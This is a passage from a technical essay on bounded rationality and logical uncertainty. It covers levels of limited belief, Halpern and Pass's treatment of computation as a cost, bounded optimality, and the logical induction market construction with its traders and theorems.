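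Artemov and Kuznets criticize these approaches for treating knowledge as all or nothing. As they see it, the approaches filter what an agent knows, and a loose filter leaves her omniscient while a tight one blocks inferences that any rational person would make. It is also hard to distinguish tic-tac-toe from chess with these approaches, since the rules determine the best strategy in both games and only the work of finding it differs. Artemov and Kuznets credit the logician Ho Ngoc Duc with proposing to measure that work. One of his systems, which he left unfinished, has a separate operator for what an agent can know within each number of reasoning steps.

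The test that Artemov and Kuznets propose requires an efficient way to find proofs, but an earlier version requires only that short proofs exist. A theory passes the earlier version if, whenever "she knows F" is true in all its models, F has a proof whose length is polynomial in the length of "she knows F".

Ordinary logics of knowledge almost certainly fail the test. They guarantee the sentence "she knows F" for every tautology F, and that sentence is hardly longer than F. Passing would require a short, easily checked proof of every tautology, and most specialists doubt that every tautology has one.

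Justification logics replace "the agent knows F" with "t is a justification for F", where the term t records how the agent could derive F. If the derivation is long, t is long too, and the test allows a correspondingly long proof. Artemov and Kuznets show that these logics pass the test. This seems sensible, because an agent who can write out a justification has already done much of the work of proving F.

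But a theory can also pass the test by not requiring an agent to know anything. One of Halpern and Pucella's theorems implies that, in the least restricted versions of their four approaches, no sentence of the form "she knows F" is true in every model, because an agent may know nothing. The test then has no claims to check, so these theories pass automatically. The test can therefore show that a theory requires too much of an agent, but not that it requires too little.

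### Belief levels

Since 2004, a series of papers has tried to require agents to make simple inferences without requiring difficult ones. *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* (Chen, Saffidine and Schwering, 2018) studies how much computation this approach requires. The approach sorts beliefs into levels. Level 0 contains what the agent has written down and what she can get by striking out excluded options. Ann's conclusion about her key is at level 0, because "not D" removes D from "C or D". At each further level, the agent can divide the possibilities into cases one more time.

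In their example, an agent knows that Sally's father is Frank or Fred. The agent also knows that if Frank is the father then Frank is rich, and that if Fred is the father then Fred is rich. At level 0 the agent can't conclude that Frank or Fred is rich. At level 1 the agent can, by considering each possible father in turn. If the father is Frank or Fred, then that man is rich, and anyone else would contradict what the agent knows.

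For any fixed level k, the known method takes time proportional to at most 2ᵏ × mᵏ⁺³, where m is the combined length of her written beliefs and the question. This is polynomial in m, but the exponent grows with k. For m = 100 and a billion steps a second, ignoring constant factors, the limits are as follows.

| Level | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁶ | a millisecond |
| 1 | 2 × 10⁸ | 0.2 seconds |
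| 2 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 40 seconds |
| 3 | 8 × 10¹² | about 2 hours |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | about 10 years |

Chen and colleagues also give evidence that no method can keep the power from growing with the level. But low levels may be enough for many everyday problems. They cite experiments by Schwering that support this for Sudoku and Minesweeper, though these tests are fairly narrow.

If the level is part of the question rather than fixed, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains both NP and coNP. Reasoning with no limit on the number of cases is in coNP, so adding a limit can apparently make the problem harder.

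This happens because a reasoner who can split into cases only a few times has to choose the splits well. Suppose she knows "F or G or H", "F or not G or H", "not F or K or H" and "not F or not K or H", and wants to derive H at level 2. She can first ask whether F is true, then ask about K if it is and about G if it isn't. She gets H in every case. If she asks about G first and F second, she gets stuck whenever F is true. An unlimited reasoner can consider all the letters in any order, but a limited one needs a plan in which the best next question may depend on the last answer. Finding such a plan is like finding a winning strategy in a game against an opponent who chooses the answers.

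A fixed, low level could answer Eells's objection that Hacking's reasoner can comply with the rules by never thinking about logic. At level 1, an agent who doesn't realise that Frank or Fred is rich has made a mistake, even if she never thought about it. But the modeller still has to choose the level, and level 1 seems too demanding for a passing thought and too lenient for an engineer checking a bridge. The right choice presumably depends on how much effort the extra thinking takes and how much the answer is worth. These logics represent neither, although Halpern later worked with Rafael Pass on a theory in which computation reduces an agent's utility.

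## The view that thinking is an act with a price

Under Hacking's laws, a person may leave an easy digit of pi uncomputed, no matter how much a bet on it pays. That looks like a mistake, but leaving the 10¹⁰⁰th digit uncomputed doesn't, because nobody can carry out the computation. Some economists and computer scientists explain the difference by treating thinking as an act with a price. They judge a reasoner by the procedure she runs, and they count the resources it uses against its result.

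*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) illustrates this with a game. A player sees a random odd number and wins $2 if she correctly says whether it is prime. A wrong answer costs her $1,000, and she can decline to answer and take $1. If thinking took no effort, she should always work out the answer, however long the number is. But for a long enough number, the extra dollar isn't worth the computation, and most people would take the $1.

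### A bet on a prime number

*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) models a decision as the choice of a machine, a program that takes an input and returns an action. Each machine has a complexity on each input, which can represent its running time, the memory it uses, or how hard the machine is to think of. The agent's utility depends on the state of the world, the input, the action and the complexity, and she chooses the machine with the highest expected utility.

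Suppose an agent is offered a bet on whether a number is prime. She wins 10 for a right answer, loses 10 for a wrong one, and gets 1 for passing. If her credence that the number is prime is 1/2, guessing has an expected payoff of 0, so without a test she should pass. A test that is always right and costs c leaves her with 10 − c, so she does better to run it than to pass only if c is less than 9. The limit on c depends on her credence.

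| Credence that the number is prime | Best choice without a test | Expected payoff | Most that a perfect test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | pass | 1 | 9 |
| 0.3 | "composite" | 4 | 6 |
| 0.1 | "composite" | 8 | 2 |
| 1/230 | "composite" | 9.91 | 0.09 |

The last row uses Yuan's estimate for hundred-digit numbers. An agent with that credence has little reason to run the test, even though it would settle the question.

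An agent can do better with a cheap, imperfect test than with a perfect one. At credence 1/2, a perfect test that costs 5 leaves her with 5. A quick test that costs 1 and is right 90 percent of the time leaves her with 9 − 1 − 1 = 7 on average, so she should use the quick test. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) give a similar justification for "quick-and-dirty" algorithms in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*. They distinguish charging for computation, as here, from capping it, for example by limiting how many internal states a machine may have. A charge can also act as a cap. In one version of the bet, a machine's first 2²⁰ steps are free and running any longer costs 10, the most the bet can pay.

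The problem with the ten programs that each print a different digit arises again here, because once the agent has seen the number, the best machine is the one that immediately prints the right answer. Halpern and Pass sometimes avoid this by having her choose a machine before she sees the number, so that the same machine has to handle every input. Otherwise they use impossible worlds, in which even a machine's running time may differ from its true value. An agent who considers "prime" and "composite" equally likely then expects to gain nothing from a machine that always prints "prime".

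### What it is worth to be spared some work

In standard decision theory, information is worth whatever it adds to the expected utility of the agent's best choice. Halpern and Pass give the example of a bond that certainly pays 1 and a stock that pays 3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise loses 4. The stock's expected payoff is 2/3, so an investor buys the bond. If she could first find out how the stock will do, she would expect 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 1 = 7/3. The information is worth 7/3 − 1 = 4/3.

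This calculation assigns no value to information that only saves work. Suppose a safe contains a number between 1 and 1000, and an agent will earn a million dollars if she learns it. The safe's combination has 40 binary digits. If someone tells her the first 20, each of the thousand numbers remains as probable as before, so the standard calculation values the hint at zero. But the hint reduces the number of combinations she has to try from about a trillion to about a million.

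If she has time for 2²⁰ attempts, her chance of opening the safe without the hint is 1 in 2²⁰, which is worth about 95 cents. With the hint she is sure to open it, so the hint is worth nearly the whole million. Halpern and Pass call this the value of computational information. They calculate it in the standard way, except that the agent chooses among machines and the resources each machine uses affect her utility. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) introduces a related quantity, the length of the shortest extra input that lets an agent reach a given level of performance with a fixed amount of work. For the safe and 2²⁰ attempts, this length is about 20 binary digits.

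The combination is an empirical fact, but the definition also applies to mathematical facts. In Halpern and Pass's version of the prime bet, learning a fast, reliable primality test is worth close to 9 to an agent who thinks primes and composites are equally likely. If she thinks someone picked the number at random from all those below 2⁴⁰, the test is worth very little, because she can already expect nearly 10 by always answering "composite". A logically omniscient agent would pay nothing for the test in either case.

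Information can also lose its value because it takes too much work to use. In another of their examples, correctly guessing a number from 1 to 100 earns 100, so a blind guess is worth 1 on average and learning the number is worth another 99. An informant offers to reveal the number to anyone who can factor the product of two large primes. If factoring is as hard as most specialists believe, talking to this informant is worth about 0.

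### When randomising costs something

A game with several agents may have no solution if computation reduces the players' payoffs. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only her own. Without such a reduction, every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium if players may randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option with probability 1/3.

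In Halpern and Pass's version of rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses a machine to play for them. They subtract 1 from the player's payoff if the machine always makes the same move, and 2 if it randomises. Before the subtraction, a randomising machine's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs of the three fixed moves. The best fixed move does at least as well and has less subtracted, so neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both make fixed moves, at least one of them could do better by switching to a different move, so there is no equilibrium.

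The result holds even without an explicit penalty for randomising. Suppose computation reduces a player's payoff only after the first 10,000 steps. A machine that tosses a fair coin at most T times gives each move a probability of the form m/2ᵀ, where m is a whole number, and no such fraction equals 1/3. But the players can get very close to 1/3, so each can choose a strategy that she would gain almost nothing by changing.

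Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if randomising does not lower a player's payoff, the players choose from finitely many deterministic machines, and there are finitely many possible inputs. They regard the cases where no equilibrium exists as a feature of the theory, which seems fair because real players find it hard to randomise. But when computation lowers payoffs, there may be no exactly optimal way for everyone to play, only nearly optimal ways.

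### What each theory optimises

Researchers in artificial intelligence had studied earlier when thinking is worth the time it takes, because their programs had to act in time. In the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations to run. Their agent estimates how much a computation would improve its decision, subtracts the expected loss from the delay, and runs the computation only if the result is positive. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* uses a similar quantity, the expected value of computation, to control how much computation a program does for medical decisions.

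*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposed optimising the whole program instead of each decision. A perfectly rational chess player would always make the best move in time, which no program can do. A program that searches every line of play would eventually find the best move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. But a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them, though nobody knows which, has the best expected score under tournament rules and is therefore bounded-optimal.

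Russell and Subramanian can identify the best program in simpler cases. Suppose a machine has three methods for making a decision, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is known to be 8 seconds, the machine should use the slowest method. If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere in the first 10 seconds, the slowest method finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its expected reward is 0.21. Running the 2-second method and then the 5-second method has an expected reward of 0.25.

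In 2020, the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out resource-rational analysis, which applies similar reasoning to people. They explain how people think by assuming that the mind makes good use of its limited resources.

| Theory | What it maximises | Over what set |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | expected utility, with thinking free | all ways of responding to observations, feasible or not |
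| Metareasoning | the utility of one decision, less the cost of reaching it | sequences of computations that end in an action |
| Bounded optimality | the expected utility of a program across a range of situations | programs that a given machine can run |
| Halpern and Pass's model | expected utility, which depends on the action and the machine's complexity | a given set of machines |
| Resource-rational analysis | the utility of the result, less the cost of the mental resources | procedures that a human mind could run |

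Halpern and Pass also use their model to explain behaviour. If each piece of evidence takes some effort to absorb, an agent should stop considering more once she is confident enough, so first impressions matter more than later evidence. Two people who start with slightly different opinions can read the same evidence in the same order, stop at different points, and reach opposite conclusions.

Halpern and Pass's model also explains why people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that lasts for a known number of rounds, although game theorists have traditionally concluded that rational players would defect throughout. A player using "tit for tat" cooperates at first and then copies the other player's previous move. The best reply is to defect only in the last round, which requires keeping count of the rounds. Halpern and Pass show that if using memory lowers a player's payoff at all, and later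 payoffs count somewhat less than earlier ones, tit for tat is an equilibrium in a long enough game.

Explanations like these may be too easy to produce because, as Halpern and Pass admit, a theorist can make *any* computable strategy optimal by setting a high enough penalty for switching away from it. The explanations are convincing only if there is separate evidence about the penalties. For the prisoner's dilemma, Halpern and Pass suggest giving players a counter that shows how many rounds remain. If the players then behave differently, keeping count was probably a burden for them.

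### Deciding how long to think

Deciding whether a test is worth doing also takes effort. If an agent must first decide whether that deliberation is worthwhile, she needs a further round of thought, and so on without end. Savage suspected a paradox of this kind. Good described a "type II" rationality that maximises expected utility after allowing for the time and effort of deliberation, but Russell and Subramanian point out that finding the best deliberation can be harder than the original problem. For example, a chess program might spend longer working out which positions to examine than it would take to examine them.

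An agent who values computations one at a time can stop too early. Suppose she has credence 1/2 that a number is prime and must say whether it is. She has a randomised test that is right 70 percent of the time, with independent errors on different runs. After one run, her answer is right with probability 0.7. A second run doesn't improve this, because it either agrees with the first or leaves her undecided. With three runs, the majority answer is right with probability 0.784. If she considers only the next run, she stops after the first, even if each run takes very little time. To avoid this, she has to compare whole sequences of computations, and there may be a huge number of them.

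The extra level of reasoning is sometimes tractable. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) considers agents that try to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost when their actions have uncertain results. If the agent's planning method is optimal and runs in polynomial time, then deciding when to plan and when to act also takes only polynomial time, though the agent must still spend computation on that decision.

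Russell and Subramanian answer the regress by having the designer do the optimising. The agent just runs the resulting program, so it never has to decide how long to think. For the prime bets, a designer might settle on a program that answers "composite" if the last digit is even or 5, runs a quick test on any other number below fifty digits, and otherwise passes. The designer's work wouldn't be worthwhile for a single bet, but it could be for a million.

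This stops the regress for the agent, but the standard now applies to a program's performance over a range of situations, so it no longer determines whether a particular belief is rational. The best program may give a wrong answer to a question that the agent could easily have checked. Someone also has to choose the range. If it contains only the question about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, the best program is the one that prints the correct digit, and Aaronson's difficulty about which family a question belongs to arises again.

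The designer also needs to know how good each program is, which depends on mathematical facts about what the program outputs and how long it takes. A designer who knew all these facts would be close to logically omniscient, while one who didn't would have to decide how long to spend on the design and so would face the same regress. Defenders can reply that a standard may be correct even if nobody can work out what meets it, and that the machine can at least run a bounded-optimal program. This is an advantage over fully coherent credences, which no program can compute, but it doesn't help anyone find the bounded-optimal program.

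### How hard the designer's problem is

Russell and Subramanian found efficient ways to construct the best program for some very simple machines, but they expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve when there were more programs to choose from. They therefore proposed a weaker standard, under which a program is good enough if some fixed increase in the machine's speed would make it match every other program on all sufficiently complex problems.

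A recent result supports their caution. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) studies a designer who chooses which features of a case to show to a person with limited attention. If the person draws the right conclusions from which features are shown, finding the best policy for choosing them is NP-hard, even when every feature is yes-or-no and she can take in only one. A designer can therefore face an intractable problem even when the only goal is to help a limited agent.

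Other results concern how much computation a good decision needs. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that for some tasks, every program with too low a limit on its running time does arbitrarily worse than the best program with a higher limit. *Looped Actor* (2026) constructs a task in which some inputs contain the text of a program. For those inputs, the correct answer is the opposite of what that program outputs within a set time. As with the program Q, no program can give the correct answer about itself within that time, so an optimal program must sometimes run for longer. Such a program can still stop early on the easy inputs, which are much more common.

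In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu (2026) considers an agent who knows exactly how a signal arises but has to work out what it implies. For example, an investor might understand a company's accounting rules but not know how probable its latest report would be if the company were in trouble. That probability follows from what she knows, so her uncertainty about it is logical. Liu proves, under an assumption weaker than P ≠ NP, that no polynomial-time method always finds the best action unless a single action is best in every state.

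Settling for less than the best action doesn't help much if the agent needs a guarantee for every signal. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and the right action has a payoff of 2 while the wrong one has a payoff of 1. The agent can get at least half of the best expected payoff by always choosing the same action. If P ≠ NP, no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee more than half after every signal. But if the number of possible signals is small enough and the agent can accept occasional failures, she can do well by simulating the process many times.

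These results suggest that the designer of a bounded agent, too, often has to accept an approximation to the best procedure, and must then decide how much effort to put into improving it. They don't establish how hard it is to find the best procedure in general.

Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their theory deducts nothing from the agent's utility for finding the best machine, or for working out the probabilities and utilities that she uses to compare machines. They suggest giving her a few machines that she understands well, one of which "thinks" by producing further options or better estimates. She can then choose sensibly at each stage from whatever she has so far. However, the choice between thinking and acting still depends on her current credences. In the prime bet, a perfect test is worth 9 at credence 1/2 and 0.09 at 1/230, and the model doesn't determine which credence she should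 have. Halpern and Pass note that they could make a deduction for computing probabilities as well, but they would then have to explain what an optimal decision is for an agent who hasn't computed any.

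## Logical induction: beliefs no efficient bettor can exploit

Logical induction is a theory of how credences in mathematical statements should develop while nobody has a proof, a question that Halpern and Pass's model leaves open. The credences form a sequence, with one set for each day of thinking, and the whole sequence fails the theory's test if a betting program with limited computing time could win unlimited money from it.

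Garrabrant and colleagues started from seventeen requirements that earlier writers had proposed for good reasoning under logical uncertainty, because it wasn't clear what would count as a solution. The list includes computability, coherence in the limit, calibration, efficiency, and a sensible treatment of old evidence. They designed their algorithm to meet only two requirements: a program must be able to compute the credences, and nobody should be able to run a Dutch book against them in practice. They then proved that these two imply ten of the others.

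### A market in sentences

Suppose a reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for every sentence of arithmetic each day, and must buy or sell shares at those prices. A share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true. Her price for a sentence is her credence in it. A *market* is the sequence of her daily price lists, and some program must be able to compute it.

A *deductive process* is a program that outputs a growing list of theorems. For example, its list on day n might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A bet on a sentence settles when the list implies the sentence or its negation by propositional logic.

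A *trader* is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. Each strategy is a formula that turns the prices so far into an order, such as "buy 3 shares of A and sell 2 of B". A trader is efficient if a program can write down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n itself, not in the number of digits in n. On day 1,000, the program might have 1,000² or 1,000³ steps.

A trader's wealth depends on bets that haven't settled, so Garrabrant and colleagues calculate it separately for each *plausible world*. A plausible world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence in a way that obeys propositional logic and makes every theorem published so far true. In a given world, the trader's net worth is its cash plus a dollar for each share it holds in a true sentence, minus a dollar for each such share it owes. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, across all days and the worlds plausible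 on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

A trader can profit without ever learning which of the sentences it bet on are true. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in total. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world.

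### Selling sevens at 20 cents

Now suppose that the price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" is always 20 cents. A trader sells one share for each n. About a tenth of the digits are 7s, so after 1,000 of these bets have settled, the trader has received $200 and paid out about $100. Its profit of about $100 keeps growing as more bets settle, so this market isn't a logical inductor.

A price of 10 cents is also wrong. A program can calculate the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so an efficient trader can find the digit before betting. Over 1,000 digits, the trader would gain 90 cents on each of about 100 sevens by buying and 10 cents on each of the other 900 or so digits by selling, for about $180 in total. The price on day n therefore has to approach $0 or $1, whichever is correct. A price of 10 cents can last only for digits that an efficient trader can't calculate in time, such as perhaps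 the 2ⁿth digit on day n.

Bets on such digits take a long time to settle. Suppose that on each day n, a trader sells a share in "the 2ⁿth digit is a 7" for 20 cents, and the bet settles on day 2ⁿ. The table shows the trader's position if none of the digits settled so far is a 7.

| Day | Settled bets | Open bets | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7 | −$5 | $2 |
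| 100 | 6 | 94 | −$74 | $20 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 991 | −$791 | $200 |

The lowest figure comes from the world where every open digit is a 7. That world is very unlikely, but the published theorems don't rule it out. This trader makes good bets, but it doesn't exploit the market because its possible loss grows without limit. If the definition ignored open bets, a trader could look rich by betting more and more on unanswered questions.

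The trader can solve this by holding at most one unsettled share at a time. Each day it spends a limited time checking whether its last bet has settled, and it waits if the check is inconclusive. With the timetable above, it would bet on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and then on a day whose number has 19,729 digits. It still makes infinitely many bets, and if about a tenth of the digits it bets on are 7s, its profit has no upper limit, so it exploits the market, though extremely slowly. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose their traders to make the proofs easy, and that cleverer ones could exploit the market sooner.

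### Building a market that no efficient trader exploits

Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor can exist by constructing one in three steps, first for a single trader and then for all efficient traders at once.

The first step is to find prices at which a given trader can't gain. Suppose a trader buys 3 × (0.40 − p) shares of a sentence when its price is p dollars, and sells if this number is negative. At 40 cents it does nothing, so the market sets the price at 40 cents. If a trader buys a share at any price, the market sets the price at a dollar, and the trader pays a dollar for something worth at most a dollar.

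With many sentences, the trader's order for one may depend on the price of another. The construction uses a rule that adds the number of shares ordered to each price, then limits the result to between $0 and $1. If the rule leaves a set of prices unchanged, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit in any world. A trader's orders have to change continuously with the prices so that Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

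If traders don't have to be continuous, the construction can fail. Let X be the sentence "today's price of X is below 50 cents". A trader who buys one share below 50 cents and sells one at 50 cents or above makes money at every price, because X is true exactly when the trader buys. A continuous trader has to move gradually from buying to selling, so at some price it does neither.

Exact solutions may involve irrational prices, so the program searches for rational ones close enough to keep the trader's gain on day n below 1/2ⁿ dollars. Over all days, these gains add up to at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or one dollar.

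The second step gives each trader a budget. For a budget of b dollars, the program scales down the trader's orders so that the trader can't lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. A trader that exploits the market already has some limit on its losses, so a large enough budget leaves its orders unchanged.

The third step pools the traders into one firm. A program can list all efficient traders by pairing every program with every polynomial and stopping each program after the number of steps its polynomial allows. The kth trader joins the firm on day k, and the firm gives the version of that trader with budget b a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. Even if every trader loses its whole budget, the firm loses at most 2 dollars, because the sum of b/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ over all k and b is 2.

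The market then applies the first step to the firm's order each day, so the firm never gains more than a dollar. If some efficient trader exploited the market, the firm would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited profit, minus at most 2 dollars for the other traders' losses. The firm's profit would then also be unlimited, which contradicts the one-dollar limit, so no efficient trader exploits this market.

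The pooling requires a time limit on traders. Without one, the firm would have to include every computable trader, and no program can list exactly those programs that always finish. Any limit would work if a program could list the traders that meet it. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a stricter limit, such as time proportional to n², to give a "dumber" inductor that runs faster.

### What the prices come to reflect

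A shorter 2017 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues gives the general reason why inexploitable prices should be good credences. If a polynomial-time method could find a logical pattern that the prices kept failing to reflect, a trader could use the method to make unlimited money. The theorems apply this argument to different kinds of pattern, and the polynomial-time bound matters much more in some theorems than in others.

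The bound on traders' running time hardly matters for the limiting prices. The price of every sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are also coherent. For example, if a theorem's price converged to 95 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day, gaining about 5 cents each time. These trades are so simple to write down that a much tighter bound would rule out incoherence in the limit just as well.

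A sentence that arithmetic neither proves nor refutes ends up with a price strictly between 0 and 1. If its price fell towards zero, a trader could spend 50 cents on a share when the price was below 50 cents, then 25 cents on another when it was below 25 cents, and so on. It would spend at most a dollar but collect an unlimited number of shares, all of which would pay in some plausible world. Writing out this trader's strategy takes about n³ log n time, which is polynomial.

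#### Provable patterns

Earlier programs, including Demski's, had also reached coherent credences in the limit. Logical inductors differ in how early their prices reflect a pattern. If a polynomial-time program can list theorems, one for each day, then the price of the nth theorem *on day n* approaches a dollar as n grows, however long the proofs are.

Some slow programs output 0, 1 or 2 for every input, although arithmetic can't prove this in general. Arithmetic can prove it for each particular input, because one can run the program on that input. For large enough n, the price of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" must be close to a dollar by day n, even if the run takes 2ⁿ days. If the price were below 99 cents on infinitely many of these days, a trader could buy a share on one of them, wait for it to pay a dollar, and repeat, gaining more than a cent each time.

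The polynomial-time bound applies here to writing the sentences. The trader has to write the nth sentence on day n but doesn't have to prove it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's claims, many of which came without proofs. After enough had turned out correct, Hardy could trust the next one before checking it.

Prices come to fit logical relations in the same way. The prices of the ten possible values of a remote digit of pi must come to total about a dollar long before anyone knows the digit. If they kept adding up to more, a trader could repeat the Dutch book against the 12-cent tickets without end. More generally, if a polynomial-time program can list groups of seven sentences with exactly three true in each, the seven prices in a group must come to total about 3 dollars, even if finding out which three are true is very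 hard.

#### Sequences that look random

A reasoner can still use frequencies when a list of sentences has no useful pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues call a list pseudorandom with frequency p if the proportion of true sentences is p in every infinite selection made by a polynomial-time rule, which may also depend continuously on the market's prices. They prove that, for such a list, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p.

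If the price were repeatedly too low, a trader could profit by buying on those days while limiting its open bets. Its decision about when to buy is one of the permitted rules, so the proportion of its purchases that pay out must approach p. This definition of randomness depends on the time bound, since the digits of pi look random only to someone who can't calculate them in time.

To put the digits well beyond what an efficient trader can compute, Garrabrant and colleagues use positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows far faster than 2ⁿ. If no permitted rule predicts those digits, the price of a 7 approaches 10 cents. A reasoner who gives credence 0.91 to a 7 at *every* such position can therefore be exploited. A trader who sells her those shares at 91 cents gains 91 cents nine times in ten and loses 9 cents otherwise, for an average gain of 81 cents.

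This theorem and the one about logical relations provide the two abilities that MIRI's researchers had been struggling to combine.

#### Calibration

A reasoner is calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the statements to which she gives credence 0.8 are true. Logical inductors have this property in the long run, provided that the proportion of true statements converges. Calibration alone doesn't mean much, because a reasoner could improve her calibration at 0.8 by giving that credence to some statements she is sure are true.

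Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result. For any selection of decidable sentences that a rule of the same kind can pick out, if the average difference between their prices and truth values converges, it converges to zero. A trader who found a selection that was always overpriced by 5 cents could sell it indefinitely. The result covers only selections that can be made in polynomial time, so prices may still have biases that only a slower method would reveal.

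The convergence condition is needed because of lists like this one. The first sentence depends on whether one remote digit of pi is even, the next 10 all depend on a second digit, the next 100 on a third, and so on. A sensible price for each sentence is 50 cents. But after a group of a billion true sentences, at least 90 percent of the sentences so far are true, so the reasoner looks badly calibrated. If the next group of ten billion were false, the error would reverse.

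For lists like this, the theorem guarantees only that the average error comes back close to zero infinitely often. The average error converges to zero if the selection is sparse enough for a polynomial-time program to determine each case's outcome before the next price is due.

### Slow convergence and arbitrary beginnings

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and say it fails their efficiency requirement. They don't give a running time, which they call "underspecified" because it depends on the sequence in which the program lists the traders and the candidate prices. The program finds its prices by brute force, checking each candidate against every combination of truth values for the sentences in that day's order. An order involving 100 sentences has about 10³⁰ combinations.

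Some of this slowness is unavoidable. Suppose a polynomial-time program could compute a logical inductor's prices. An efficient trader could run that program each day to learn the price of X, the sentence about its own price, before placing an order. The trader would buy if the price was going to be below 50 cents and sell otherwise, gaining at least 50 cents on each bet. The continuity rule wouldn't prevent this, because the order would be fixed in advance. So a logical inductor has to use more than polynomial time to be safe from polynomial-time traders.

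A separate problem is that no program can work out in general how many days to wait for an accurate price, just as none could for the earlier credences that are computable only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this even for theorems, whose prices are certain to approach a dollar.

This rules out a general formula for the waiting time, but useful estimates might still be possible for particular kinds of sentence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists the lack of effective estimates as a gap in the theory. It also points out that the theory puts no upper bound on what a reasoner with limited resources can do.

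Even more awkwardly, one can change the prices on any finite number of days without affecting whether the market is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price on day 23 to zero. Exploitation requires unlimited profit, and a trader can make only a finite amount from finitely many mispriced days. By the same reasoning, a logical inductor may spend the first billion days pricing the claim that a digit of pi is 7 at 91 cents, for every remote digit. This policy violates the criterion only if it continues forever, so no credence that a person holds during her lifetime can violate the criterion.

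Nobody would deliberately ruin the prices on day 23, and a well-designed inductor might have good prices early on. But those prices would be good because of the algorithm's design rather than because it meets the criterion, and the theorems provide no way to compare designs over a period that anyone could observe.

Garrabrant and colleagues defend their work by comparing it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, the source of the universal semimeasure. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, but its basic method of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in statistics and machine learning. They suggest building a market for some limited subject, with a small collection of very fast traders and approximate prices. They say it is an open empirical question whether such a market would give good credences. The comparison is a good reason to study logical inductors,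 but it doesn't help someone decide what to believe today.

The algorithm also fails to meet some of the other requirements. It is computable and coherent in the limit, so by Sawin and Demski's theorem it can't become certain of every true generalisation. It also can't direct its computation at one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, so it doesn't answer Savage's question about the effort of thinking. It gets better at finding patterns in facts it already has, which Garrabrant and colleagues count as a weak solution to the problem of old evidence. But unlike Einstein, it finds new "theories" only by going through all possible polynomial-time methods.

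### Learning to choose

A logical inductor has credences but makes no decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea directly to choices. The agent faces a sequence of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. It never learns what reward the other options would have given.

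For example, suppose an agent must choose between an option that pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1, and one that pays 0.6 for certain. As Savage pointed out, under the standard theory she should calculate the digit first. But if she can't predict it better than chance, it seems rational to take the 0.6.

In place of traders, the theory has *hypotheses*. Each one recommends an option in every round and promises a reward for taking it. The agent has to consider every hypothesis that a program can compute within some time limit, and she must meet two conditions:

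- **No overestimation.** In the long run, her average estimate is no higher than her average reward.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than her own estimate in infinitely many rounds, she must have evidence against it. She has to test it by following its recommendation on some occasions, and its record, the sum of reward minus promise over those tests, must fall without limit.

Suppose that in each round the agent can bet on a new remote binary digit of pi, which pays 0.5 on average, or take a sure payment that varies from round to round. A hypothesis that promises 0.7 for betting on the digit loses 0.2 per test, so its record after 100 tests is about −20, and she may go on rejecting it. A hypothesis that promises 0.45 gains 0.05 per test, so she can't keep rejecting it, and her estimates must eventually be at least 0.45. The same is true of 0.49, 0.499 and so on.

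A hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount will always have a record of zero, so she can't keep rejecting it either. So in the long run, her estimates must be at least as high as the larger of 0.5 and the sure payment. Since she doesn't overestimate, she must also earn at least that much on average. If she can't predict the digits, she must almost always take the sure payment when it is above 0.5 and bet on the digit when it is below.

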